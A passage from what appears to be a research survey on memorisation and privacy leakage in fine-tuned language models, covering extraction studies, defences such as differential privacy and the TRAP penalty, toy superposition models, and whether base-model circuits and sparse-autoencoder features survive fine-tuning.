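The financial documents provide better evidence of leakage. After fine-tuning, the number of addresses the model reproduced rose from 577 to 990, and the number of emails from 2,176 to 2,695. Names rose only from 3,402 to 3,601, and many of those were easy to guess because the dataset sometimes uses placeholders such as "John Doe". On the pathology reports, fine-tuning reduced the number of names from the dataset that the model produced from 196 to 81. Szep and colleagues suggest that the base model had been inventing plausible names, and that fine-tuning taught it a clinical style that uses fewer names.

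The same problem affects their result on repetition. How often a name appeared in the discharge letters explained only 24 per cent of the variation in how often the model produced it, and they conclude that frequency is a poor predictor of memorisation. The two studies repeated different things, which may explain why this seems to contradict Noor and colleagues. Noor and colleagues repeated a value together with its context and trained the model to output it. A surname in hospital letters recurs in different contexts, often for different patients, and the model is never trained to output it. Some of the most frequent details were in document headers, and the model memorised those only when the learning rate was ten times higher. Frequency alone may matter less than how often training rewards the model for predicting a detail in a particular context.

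Even before fine-tuning, larger models reproduced more names than smaller ones (83 for Llama 3.1 8B and 25 for the 1B model). Fine-tuning lowered the count to 48 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90 to 70 for Gemma 3 12B, but raised it for most of the smaller models. These counts come from single runs, and the 1B model's results show how much runs can vary, so the counts are weak evidence that larger models leak less after fine-tuning.

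### Tasks and tuning methods

Leakage may depend on the task. An earlier study led by Shenglai Zeng, cited by Szep and colleagues, found that fully fine-tuned models memorised more of their training text on generative tasks such as summarisation and dialogue than on classification. This is plausible, because a summary has many more tokens for the model to fit than a class label.

Szep and colleagues found the opposite order for incidental details. The model leaked the most from the financial documents, which it only had to classify. But their datasets also differed in language, size and how guessable the names were, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the task. In a narrower experiment, requiring the model to answer in a fixed format on the pathology reports made almost no difference to leakage.

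The tuning method may matter more. According to Noor and colleagues, a 2022 study led by Fatemehsadat Mireshghallah found that a model's vulnerability to membership inference and extraction varied with how it was adapted. More recently, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested tuning methods on their mixture in which 20 of 2,000 examples had unguessable answers. On their scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect identification, full fine-tuning left the rare answers almost perfectly identifiable. Leakage was 0.51 with a LoRA adapter of rank 64 and 0.17 with one of rank 1, close to the 0.11 of an untrained model. Training fewer weights reduced leakage here without raising held-out loss, which was slightly lower with the rank-1 adapter than with full fine-tuning. On the discharge letters, by contrast, raising the rank from 8 to 64 did not change the total number of names reproduced, but it increased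 the number of different names from 17 to 23.

### Preference tuning and reinforcement learning

These experiments measure leakage from supervised fine-tuning, and their results may not carry over to the other two kinds of fine-tuning. At the rate assumed earlier, a 500-token reference answer contains about 1,300 bits, and the supervised loss pushes the model to fit all of them. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail score supplies at most one bit for each answer the model writes. The model therefore probably stores much less about each example, although many epochs over the same prompts could still teach it which final answer goes with which prompt.

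Preference tuning trains on whole texts, so it supplies more information, but it makes some of those texts less probable. Szep and colleagues used it to reduce leakage, treating passages containing real names as the worse response and copies with the names masked as the better one. In the 8B model, this cut the number of names reproduced from 48 to 3, far below the base model's 83. A model that had only lost its memory of the letters should still guess about as well as the base model, so this one had probably learned to avoid giving names at all. The names may still be in the weights, and testing outputs can't settle whether they are. The experiment also doesn't show whether a preference dataset leaks its own contents, such as the private comments or rejected drafts of the people who wrote it.

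### Fine-tuning can bring back older data

Fine-tuning can also increase leakage of data from earlier training. In *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues taught six models of 0.1 to 4 billion parameters to associate people with their email addresses, using 3,000 pairs from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. They then trained the models on Wikipedia text, and the models gave fewer of the addresses when asked. Fine-tuning the models on their own answers raised recovery of 100 target addresses by 6 to 21 percentage points, even though nobody had supplied the correct addresses.

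Email addresses are often based on a person's name, so the models might only have become better at guessing. Li and colleagues tested this by applying the same trained adapters to two matched models. Recovery rose from 42 to 63 per cent in the model that had previously trained on the targets, but didn't rise in the one that hadn't. Recovery also improved when the fine-tuning data concerned entirely different people. The effect was much weaker when the associations were random or after a procedure designed to make the model unlearn them.

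The forgotten addresses came from a controlled training stage, not ordinary pretraining, where a model would usually have trained on each address fewer times and much longer ago. The result still complicates any comparison of leakage from pretraining and fine-tuning data. Text from early in training may seem safe because the model no longer produces it, then become recoverable after fine-tuning on something else. Overfitting to the new data can't explain this, since the recovered addresses weren't in it.

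### Removing overfitting to see whether leakage stops

If overfitting causes fine-tuning data to leak, removing the overfitting should stop the leakage. Noor and colleagues provide a rough test of this, because they also trained each model with gradient clipping and, separately, with differentially private training. Gradient clipping caps how strongly any one example can change the weights in a single step. Differentially private training clips in the same way and adds random noise.

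The table shows the loss gap between unseen and inserted values, and the share of inserted values that the model reproduced across all six levels.

| Model | Gap, ordinary | Extracted | Gap, clipped | Extracted | Gap, private | Extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.638 | 45.7% | 0.594 | 28.8% | −0.006 | 0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.358 | 34.6% | 0.211 | 15.2% | 0.018 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.227 | 7.3% | 0.250 | 9.1% | −0.012 | 0% |
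| VaultGemma-1B | 0.212 | 5.4% | 0.178 | 4.5% | −0.026 | 0% |

Under ordinary training, the models with larger gaps leaked more. Clipping reduced the gap and the leakage in three models but increased both in Gemma-3-1B. Private training removed the gap and the leakage in all four models. Four models is a small sample, but we would expect this pattern if overfitting to these values makes them extractable.

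However, the gap is a poor predictor of which particular values will leak. Across the models trained without noise, extracted values had a lower loss than unextracted ones 69 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. A more elaborate membership test scored only 54 per cent. A company could use the average gap to judge whether a model is risky, but it would have to attempt extraction to find out whose details are exposed.

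Private training is also an imprecise test because it reduces all learning. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task where guessing gets about a third right, LLaMA's accuracy fell from 79 to 47 per cent and VaultGemma's from 54 to 32. Gemma-2-2B is more informative because a model that has learned little will leak little, whereas Gemma-2-2B leaked nothing and still reached 74 per cent, down from 87.

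The formal guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. Under differential privacy with a budget of ε, adding or removing one training record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure. Noor and colleagues used ε = 5, which gives a factor of about 148. For 50 copies of a record, the budget is multiplied by 50 and the guarantee becomes meaningless. The finding that nothing leaked at 50 copies is therefore empirical, and a stronger test might overturn it. Szep and colleagues also note that the method protects the person who contributed a record but not necessarily a person mentioned in many records.

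### What early stopping leaves behind

Early stopping is a milder way to limit overfitting, but it leaves some memorisation behind. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues took the worst of their four memorisation scores at each model's best-validation checkpoint, again on a scale from 0 to 1. A 70-million-parameter model fine-tuned on student essays scored 0.71 for the personal details, while values up to about 0.17 could arise by chance. In the mixture with 20 unguessable answers, the early-stopped model had memorised those answers almost perfectly.

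Overfitting could cause leakage even when a model's average validation loss is low, because the model can still be badly overfit on a few rare details.

Standard remedies for overfitting did little better. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, left the essay score at 0.62. The Goldfish loss, which omits some tokens from training so that the model can't learn a passage word for word, lowered it to 0.52 at its strongest setting. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues explain that such methods restrict tokens with high losses or large gradients, or tokens chosen at random. A token may have a high loss because it belongs to a private number or because it belongs to a general pattern that the model is still learning.

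### Penalising only what is specific to an example

TRAP, the penalty that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues developed, tries to separate the two. It uses a token's TRA, the target model's advantage in log-probability over its twin trained on the other half of the data. They train the twin first and freeze it, and then train the target with this loss for each token:

−log p_target(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) + w × max(0, TRAₜ − τ)

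The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is a penalty, weighted by w, that applies only when the target's advantage over its twin exceeds a threshold τ. If w is 2 and τ is 0.05, the phone-number token in the earlier example, which had a probability of 0.9 and a TRA of 4.5, has an ordinary loss of 0.1 and a penalty of 8.9. The token in a common phrase, which the twin predicted nearly as well, has a penalty of only 0.07, so training penalises the phone number far more heavily without anyone having to label it as private.

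When a token's advantage is above the threshold, the penalty multiplies the token's usual gradient by 1 − w, where w is the penalty's weight. A weight of 0.5 halves the gradient and a weight of 1 cancels it. A weight of 2 reverses it, so training lowers the token's probability until its advantage is back at the threshold.

Limiting each token also limits whole passages. If a passage has L tokens and none has a TRA above τ, adding up the log-probabilities gives

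p_target(passage) ≤ e^(Lτ) × p_twin(passage)

For six tokens and a threshold of 0.5, the factor is e³, or about 20. If the twin would produce a phone number once in a million attempts, the target would produce it at most 20 times in a million. At a threshold of 0.05, the factor is 1.35. At a threshold of zero, which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used in most runs, the target can't give the passage a higher probability than the twin does. The bound holds only if no token exceeds the threshold. The penalty encourages this but doesn't guarantee it, so each passage has to be checked. If some tokens exceed the threshold, the amounts by which they exceed it add to the exponent.

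The next table compares methods on the essays, using a 70-million-parameter model, and on the mixture with 20 unguessable answers, using a 160-million-parameter model. Training stopped at each model's best-validation checkpoint. The TRAP rows use w = 2 and τ = 0.05 without an adapter, and w = 1 and τ = 0 with one.

| Method | Essays: held-out loss | Essays: leakage | Mixture: held-out loss | Mixture: leakage |
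|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | about 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.012 | close to 1 |
| Dropout | 3.48 | 0.62 | 0.010 | 0.96 |
| Goldfish loss | 3.59 | 0.52 | 0.025 | 0.72 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 3.36 | 0.21 | 0.007 | 0.51 |
| Differential privacy | 3.73 | 0.17 | 0.050 | 0.14 |
| TRAP | 3.55 | 0.12 | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| TRAP with LoRA, rank 64 | 3.37 | 0.17 | 0.008 | 0.14 |

TRAP and differential privacy both reduced leakage to about the level of chance, but differential privacy raised the loss much more. The model's loss on the essays was 3.91 before fine-tuning, so differential privacy undid more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. On the mixture, it quadrupled the loss, even with a privacy budget of 64, which is too large to guarantee much privacy. TRAP raised the loss slightly in both cases, and combining it with LoRA avoided this increase.

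This is a more specific causal test than the others. TRAP removes the part of the fit that is particular to the target's examples and leaves most of the rest, and the leakage nearly disappears. The other three scores, which don't use the twin, fell as well as TRA. A drop in TRA alone would be circular evidence, since the penalty trains against it.

Experiments with other reference models support the same conclusion. When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues replaced the twin with the pretrained base model, the penalty applied to everything the model had learned from the task, and the model got worse at the task while its memorisation hardly changed. When they trained the target and the twin together, each penalised against the other, the essay score fell only from 0.71 to 0.46. Both models had raised the same probabilities, which closed the gap between them without removing the memorisation.

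TRAP raised held-out loss more on the clinical cases. With a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 cases, ordinary fine-tuning reached a loss of 2.28. TRAP with a weight of 2 lowered leakage to 0.38 but raised the loss to 2.64, and a weight of 4 lowered leakage to 0.24, within the range of chance, at a loss of 2.92. LoRA alone gave the same protection at a loss of 3.11, and differential privacy gave slightly more at 3.93. With Llama 3.1 8B, TRAP halved the leakage and raised the loss by about 0.1. Each test used only 20 private diagnoses, so small differences in leakage mean little.

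Too strong a penalty can expose training data in a new way. Some heavily penalised models had higher loss on details from their training data than on unseen details, and a tester who knew this could use the high loss to identify training data. Such reversals count as leakage in the scores above. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues didn't test an adversary who trains similar models to learn how the defence changes the outputs.

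The target also trains on only half of the data, although it still outperformed the other defences, which used all of it. The method depends on each private detail being in only one half. If a patient's phone number appears in both, the twin learns it too, its TRA stays low and the penalty never applies. Anyone using TRAP on medical records would have to split them by patient instead of by document, and details that several patients share, such as a family's address, could still end up in both halves.

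## Whether overfitted networks store examples in place of general features

Interpretability researchers usually look for features that represent general properties. If an overfitted network's features represent particular training examples instead, researchers will be looking for the wrong things. The main theoretical reason to expect features of this kind comes from very small networks whose internal space is two-dimensional.

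### How superposition works

A layer with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. It can represent more than m features if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Overlap causes interference, because an active feature makes every feature that overlaps with it look slightly active too. This does little harm if features are sparse (each is absent from most inputs), because overlapping features are then seldom active together.

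For example, five features can share two dimensions if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with a strength of 1, reading the activation along the five directions gives 1 for that feature, cos 72° = 0.31 for its two neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 for the other two. The network can remove the unwanted readings by subtracting 0.31 from each and then applying ReLU, which sets negative results to zero. This leaves the active feature with a reading of 0.69, which slightly larger weights can restore to 1.

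*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that small networks trained on unlimited artificial data with sparse features arrange those features in pentagons, tetrahedrons and similar shapes. It also warns that this regular geometry may be partly specific to the toy setting. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) has since proved that these toy models arrange features regularly if they use all of their capacity.

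### A network that stores examples

Henighan and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of T examples. Each example is a list of 10,000 numbers, one per feature. A feature has a one in a thousand chance of being active, so a typical example has about ten active features. The network compresses each example x into two numbers, h, and then tries to reconstruct the original:

h = Wx

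x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each of the 10,000 columns of W is one feature's direction in the plane, h is the point where the network places the example, and b contains an adjustable offset for each feature. Henighan and colleagues trained the network for 50,000 epochs, updating it once per epoch on the whole training set.

With few training examples, the feature directions are scattered irregularly, but the points for the examples form a regular polygon with T corners. With many examples, five of the 10,000 features form a pentagon and the network largely ignores the rest. Between these extremes, neither the features nor the examples are neatly arranged, and the loss on new examples peaks, which is another case of double descent.

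Examples are easy to store this way because any two of them have only about a 1 per cent chance of sharing an active feature. Each example acts like a very sparse feature, and since the network processes one example at a time, no two are ever active together. With unlimited numerical precision, the network could fit any number of non-overlapping examples around a circle. But neighbouring examples get closer as the number of examples, T, grows, so the weights have to grow to keep them apart. Exact reconstruction requires each example's squared distance from the centre to be 1 / (1 − cos(360°/T)), which is 1.4 for 5 examples and 507 for 100.

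To measure how much of the space each example has to itself, Henighan and colleagues define its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

Here ĥᵢ is hᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all the examples, including i. An example that overlaps with no other has a dimensionality of 1. If two examples share the same point and overlap with no others, each has a dimensionality of 1/2.

In a regular polygon all the points have the same length, which cancels out, so the denominator is a sum of squared cosines. For T = 5 this is 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, and each example has a dimensionality of 2/5. For T = 100, the squared cosines average one half around the circle and add up to 50, so each example has a dimensionality of 1/50. In general the dimensionality is m/T.

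Applying the same formula to the columns of W gives the dimensionality of each feature. In networks trained on few examples, each example had the predicted dimensionality of m/T, and the features had very low dimensionality. In networks trained on many examples, the five pentagon features had by far the highest dimensionality, though each was below 2/5 because the other 9,995 features each added a little to the denominator.

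Henighan and colleagues suggest that memorisation and overfitting occur when a network uses "data point features" like these instead of general ones. They expect this theory to be too simple and leave open whether it applies to real models at all.

### When general features appear

Two researchers replicated the main result in comments published with the original paper. Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes, but at different dataset sizes. The messy middle regime began at about 100 examples instead of 700, and general features appeared at about 20,000 instead of 5,000. His test losses in the middle regime reached 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the differences. Marius Hobbhahn also found double descent, using a tenth as many features and making each ten times as common. The transition came at datasets about a tenth the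 size. He saw the same pattern with other loss functions and with an extra ReLU inside the network.

Jermyn then looked for what determines when a network starts to learn general features. Changing how common the features were moved this transition, and in each case the networks learned general features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the dataset. This rule was less exact in networks with more than two dimensions. It makes sense if a network has to encounter a feature in several combinations before it can distinguish it from the features that happen to accompany it. Changing the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, did not move the transition. This is evidence against the explanation that the polygon of examples breaks down because weight decay stops the network from spreading the corners far enough apart.

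If something similar holds for language models, extra epochs can't make up for missing variety. A property found in one of every 200 examples appears only five times in a fine-tuning set of a thousand, and repeating the set shows the model the same five examples again. This limits only what the model can newly learn from the set, not the features it acquired in pretraining.

Jermyn also tried repeating a single example within a large dataset. Two or three copies made little difference. With five copies among 30,000 examples, the repeated example took one corner of the pentagon, and the network learned four general features instead of five. The copies made up less than 0.02 per cent of the training set but displaced a fifth of the features the network would otherwise have learned. The proportion is so high because a two-dimensional space has room for only about five features or examples.

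### Repeated pretraining data and induction heads

Anthropic had already found that repeating a small part of the training data could do disproportionate damage to a language model. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. In one set of runs, 90 per cent of these tokens were unique and the rest were copies of a small sample. An 800-million-parameter model did worst when the sample was 0.1 per cent of the data, repeated 100 times, which raised its loss on new text to about that of a model half its size.

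Fewer or many more repeats did less harm. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the harm is greatest when the repeated sample is small enough to memorise but large enough to take up much of the model's capacity. They use rough numbers to show why memorising would lower the training loss. The full-sized model has a loss of about 2.0 per token and one half its size has about 2.2, while memorised text has a loss of zero. If the model gives up half its effective size to memorise the repeated tenth, its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly better than 2.0.

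However, storage alone may not explain the damage. The repeated sample was 100 million tokens long, or about 290 million bits at a loss of 2.0 nats per token. That is only a tenth of the model's capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter.

The damage was greatest in the model's ability to copy from its context. Language models copy partly through induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) studied in detail. Each attention layer has several units called heads. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Pot" was followed by "ter" earlier in a story, the head helps predict "ter" the next time "Pot" appears. It relies on another head, which records at each token which token came before it. The pair works on any text, including strings the model has never trained on, so it is a clear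 example of a general mechanism.

Hernandez and colleagues tested how well models copy text, using a paragraph from a Harry Potter novel repeated eleven times. When 3 per cent of the training tokens were repeats, at the most harmful frequency, the models' loss on ordinary text was no worse than that of models about 15 per cent smaller, but some copied only as well as models a third of their size. A measure of how well attention heads find earlier matches also fell disproportionately, to the level expected of models about a third smaller.

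In a two-layer model, a head that does simpler matching seemed to have replaced the induction head entirely. But when Hernandez and colleagues tried to trace the damage inside such a model, they could not clearly determine whether the induction head had weakened or other heads were interfering with it.

This is evidence that memorising can displace a general mechanism in a real language model, at least while the model is first forming that mechanism. Much of the damage was reversible. A badly affected model quickly forgot the repeated text when fine-tuned on fresh Python code. It still did worse than a model trained on Python from scratch, as if it were 1.6 times smaller, but this was far less than the original damage.

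### The argument for fine-tuned models

The inference from these experiments to a fine-tuned language model needs four premises:

1. Repeated passes over a small dataset make the model overfit.
2. Overfit networks represent training examples in place of general features.
3. This is true even if the network already has general features when it starts to memorise.
4. Fine-tuning changes the network enough to remove or displace those features.

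If all four premises hold, many features that researchers identified in the base model should be missing after fine-tuning, replaced by example-specific directions. As the earlier sections showed, premise 1 is well supported for sets of about a thousand examples, but the other three have much weaker support.

### Memorising with general features already in place

The toy networks started from random weights, so examples and features competed for unused capacity. In fine-tuning, the model already has general features, and it can often fit a new example more easily by using them than by replacing them.

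The addition experiment in *Reason to Rote* shows how this can work. Its small networks also started from random weights, but they learned to add before they memorised the wrong answers, and they kept computing the right answers afterwards. The researchers read out the answer that each layer's activations pointed to on the mislabelled problems. In the second-to-last layer, this was the correct sum about half the time and the memorised answer about a tenth of the time. In the last layer, it was almost always the memorised answer.

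The networks had also kept most of the structure of their neurons. One neuron normally responded to sums in certain ranges. When the network memorised 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the true sum is 7564), that neuron's activation on this problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18, but its broad pattern of responses stayed the same. When the researchers restored the neurons' activations from before memorisation, the network no longer gave most of the memorised wrong answers but still solved new problems. These overfit networks stored examples as exceptions to a general method that they still used.

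Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, came closer to fine-tuning by starting from partly trained Pythia models. They continued pretraining two copies of a model on the same text, but also trained one copy repeatedly on a few new passages. Models started from later checkpoints memorised longer stretches than those started from earlier ones, and ordinary text was generally easier to memorise than the same tokens in random order. Both results suggest that memorisation uses what a model has already learned about language.

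They then transferred activations from the copy that had memorised the passages to the one that had not, which sometimes made the second copy produce the next memorised token. In most layers, more than half of these successes did not need the first copy's weights for that layer, because the second copy's own weights produced the same token from the transferred input. A few lower layers were exceptions and probably held more of the memorised information. No single transfer could reproduce a whole passage, and success fell almost to zero by the fourth token. A direction that represented an entire passage, as in the toy model, should have done better.

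*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) supports the same view with one-layer transformers. The researchers froze the attention weights at various points in training and trained only the MLP weights on new sequences. The networks memorised these better when their attention layers already separated different inputs well.

This is fairly strong evidence against premise 3 as a general rule. But in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the new passages made up less than 0.04 per cent of the training text. The rest was ordinary text, which a model needs its general features to predict well. Small-data fine-tuning usually includes no such text, so features that don't help predict the examples could decay without affecting the training loss.

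### How much fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning usually makes small, unevenly distributed changes to a network's weights. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured larger updates in the later layers of two OLMo 2 models and describes the lowest layers as almost a frozen feature extractor. If so, features in the early layers are the most likely to survive. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that models could learn new tasks mainly by changing weights that had less effect on their existing abilities. Because the method steers training towards those weights, the result shows that such learning is possible, but not that ordinary fine-tuning works this way.

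A model can memorise even when its internal features are fixed. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes a comparison in which training only the output layer carried the highest risk of memorisation. Everything below that layer stays unchanged, so memorised examples can't have displaced any features there, and the new information is in how the output layer uses those features.

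Larger networks also have far more room to store both examples and features. In toy models with 10,240 features, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that m dimensions could strongly represent many more than m features, up to roughly m²/2. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, that would be about 8 million features. Real layers may not follow this formula, but a thousand extra directions would take up little of a space that large. In Jermyn's model, a single repeated example took up a fifth of the space.

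Premise 4 may still be true in some cases. A high learning rate can move activations a long way, as in the experiments by Rofin and colleagues, so fine-tuning with one might damage many features. But that damage would come from the size of the updates, and we can learn little about that from the toy model.

### Where language models hold memorised text

If a network stored memorised examples instead of general features, removing the memorised information should leave it with little general ability. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this information using curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

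The loss on a memorised passage is very sensitive to changes in a few weight directions, which differ from passage to passage. Suppose the loss on each of 1,000 passages has a curvature of 100 in a direction that affects no other passage, and a curvature of 1 in a direction shared by all of them. Averaged over the passages, the curvature is 0.1 in each passage-specific direction and 1 in the shared direction. Memorised text is therefore probably stored in directions with low average curvature, which researchers can find without knowing which passages the model has memorised.

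Merullo and colleagues split weight matrices in three late MLP layers of OLMo 2 7B into components and ranked the components by estimated average curvature. They kept the highest-ranked ones, up to 60 per cent of the total curvature, and removed the rest. The table shows how the edited model performed.

| Test | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised pretraining passages reproduced exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% |
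| Memorised historical quotations reproduced exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.0 | 22.8 |
| Logical reasoning, relative to the original model | 100% | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text, relative to the original | 100% | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts, relative to the original | 100% | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, relative to the original | 100% | 66–74% |

Memorised text is only partly separable from general ability. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned correctly up to the last step and then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Its recall of rare facts also declined more than its recall of common ones. Arithmetic and recall of rare facts may depend on narrowly used directions, much as memorised passages do, whether or not the model has memorised the particular problem.

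In the same study, Merullo and colleagues edited a network that was certainly overfit, an image classifier trained for 300 epochs on a dataset in which 10 per cent of the images had random labels. Before the edit, it gave the random label for 82 per cent of those images and the true label for about 10 per cent. Afterwards, it gave the random label for 3.5 per cent and the true label for 66.5 per cent, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. It must have kept general features sufficient to recognise the mislabelled images, even while it was giving the memorised answers. This is the clearest evidence here against premise 2, although a classifier trained mostly on correct labels would be expected to keep such features.

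Researchers disagree about which parts of a language model hold memorised text. *Don't Forget!* traced how training on memorised passages changed Pythia models and found the strongest effects in the lower layers, especially in the MLPs. Setting at most one in 50,000 of Pythia-1B's parameters to zero stopped it from reproducing the 64 passages tested and only modestly affected other text. But most of those parameters were in attention layers. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough to stop them from reproducing the passages.

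*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) also reduced verbatim reproduction by removing attention heads that seemed redundant for ordinary prediction. This doesn't necessarily show where a passage is stored, since the removed heads may only help to retrieve it. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) notes that some studies point to early layers and others to late ones, and argues that the location depends on the form of memorisation.

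These language-model studies all concern pretraining text, and there is less evidence on fine-tuning data. Savine (2025), in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, trained LoRA adapters on different attention matrices of Llama 2, using medical reports of adverse drug effects. After three epochs, membership inference worked better with adapters on the value and output matrices, which determine what information a head passes on, than with adapters on the query and key matrices, which determine which tokens it attends to. Adapters of higher rank memorised more, up to a point.

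Savine's comparison shows which matrices memorise most readily when they are the ones trained. It doesn't show whether the resulting activations represent whole examples, as the polygons do, or small exceptions to general features, as in the addition networks. The answer may also depend on the data. A model can build on many existing features to learn a worked solution but very few to learn a random account number, so example-specific directions seem most likely to form for data like the account number.

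## Whether circuits and features found in a base model survive fine-tuning

Developers fine-tune the same base model in many ways, and building new interpretability tools for every version is expensive. Researchers therefore often build a tool on the base model and apply it to the fine-tuned versions. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a dictionary of about 2.1 million features from the GPT-4o base model to analyse later versions of that model.

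Whether circuits and features found in a base model remain useful after fine-tuning depends on how they are used. A researcher who has traced how a model solves a task needs to know whether the fine-tuned model still uses the same circuit. A researcher with a dictionary of features needs to know whether it can still describe the model's activations. A monitor that raises an alarm when a certain feature is active works only if the feature still responds to the same inputs. Fine-tuning could break the monitor but leave the circuit and the dictionary usable.

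### Whether the same circuit does the work

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. Each problem lists the contents of seven boxes (e.g. "The apple is in box F") and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple".

To find the circuit, they ran the model on a problem and replaced the signal between two components with the signal from a scrambled problem. If the probability of the right answer fell sharply, the connection mattered. The circuit they found has 72 attention heads in four groups. One group seems to collect information about each box, another detects the position of the right object in the text, a third passes this position to the end of the prompt, and the last looks up the object at that position.

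They then fixed the output of each of the other heads at its average and measured how much of the full model's accuracy remained, a ratio they call faithfulness. The table shows this ratio for Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, Llama-7B's circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
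| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero. In the two arithmetic models, the original circuit alone did better than the full Llama-7B model, so fine-tuning had made the existing heads more effective.

To find out which heads had improved, Prakash and colleagues ran Goat and Llama-7B on the same problem and replaced the output of one group of heads in Llama-7B with the output of the same heads in Goat. Replacing the group that looks up the object was enough to raise Llama-7B to Goat's accuracy. This is good evidence that the two models represent the information in compatible ways, since otherwise Llama-7B's later layers could not have used the output from Goat's heads.

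The circuits look less alike when researchers search for each one from scratch. The search in Goat found 175 heads, including 54 of the 72 in Llama-7B's circuit when matched group by group. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning adds components to the circuit. But they began pruning from 200 heads in Goat and only 90 in Llama-7B, so the method may explain some of the difference in size. Llama-7B also scored 0.77 using only the 175 heads, better than with all its heads, so many of the added heads were probably useful for the task before fine-tuning.

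Llama-7B could already solve most of these problems. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning changes circuits more when the base model does badly at the task. They chose five kinds of mathematical problem that Pythia-1.4B mostly got wrong. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, for instance, its accuracy rose from 18 to 79 per cent with fine-tuning. They trained on 1,600 to 4,000 examples per task for two to four epochs.

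Their circuits consist of nodes, which are components such as attention heads, and edges, which are the connections between them. They estimated how much each edge affected the loss and kept the most important 5 per cent. They repeated this at successive checkpoints and computed a change rate:

change rate = (1/n) Σₜ (number changed between checkpoints t and t+1) / (number in the initial circuit)

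Edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. Most of the changes were in the middle and later layers, and they became smaller as training went on. Some of the difference between edges and nodes probably comes from how they are defined, because a node can stay in the circuit as long as one of its edges does.

The edges that changed seem to matter for learning the task. Wang and colleagues tried a form of LoRA that gives more trainable weights to the five layers whose edges had changed most. It reached 82.7 per cent on the problems with numbers up to 300, compared with 77.5 per cent when they chose the five layers at random. Ordinary LoRA with slightly more trainable weights reached 78.4 per cent.

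The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because an old circuit can remain useful even if a new search would return a rather different one. The faithfulness test measures whether the old components are still sufficient, while the change rate measures whether a new search finds the same ones. By the second measure, even the circuits of Llama-7B and Goat look quite different, since they share only 54 of the 193 heads in either circuit.

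### Describing activations with an old dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, use this version for an activation x:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrix W_enc gives each feature in the dictionary a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, producing the code z. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the second line adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their scores. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are adjustable offsets. Training minimises the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂. In this study, the dictionaries had 65,536 features, with up to 100 active at once.

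A common measure of how well an SAE describes a model is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation, and both sums run over many tokens. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than using the average activation for every token.

Researchers can also replace a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes an early test of this kind on Mistral-7B. An SAE trained on the base model preserved 98.85 per cent of the chat model's performance, compared with 99.01 per cent for one trained on the chat model itself.

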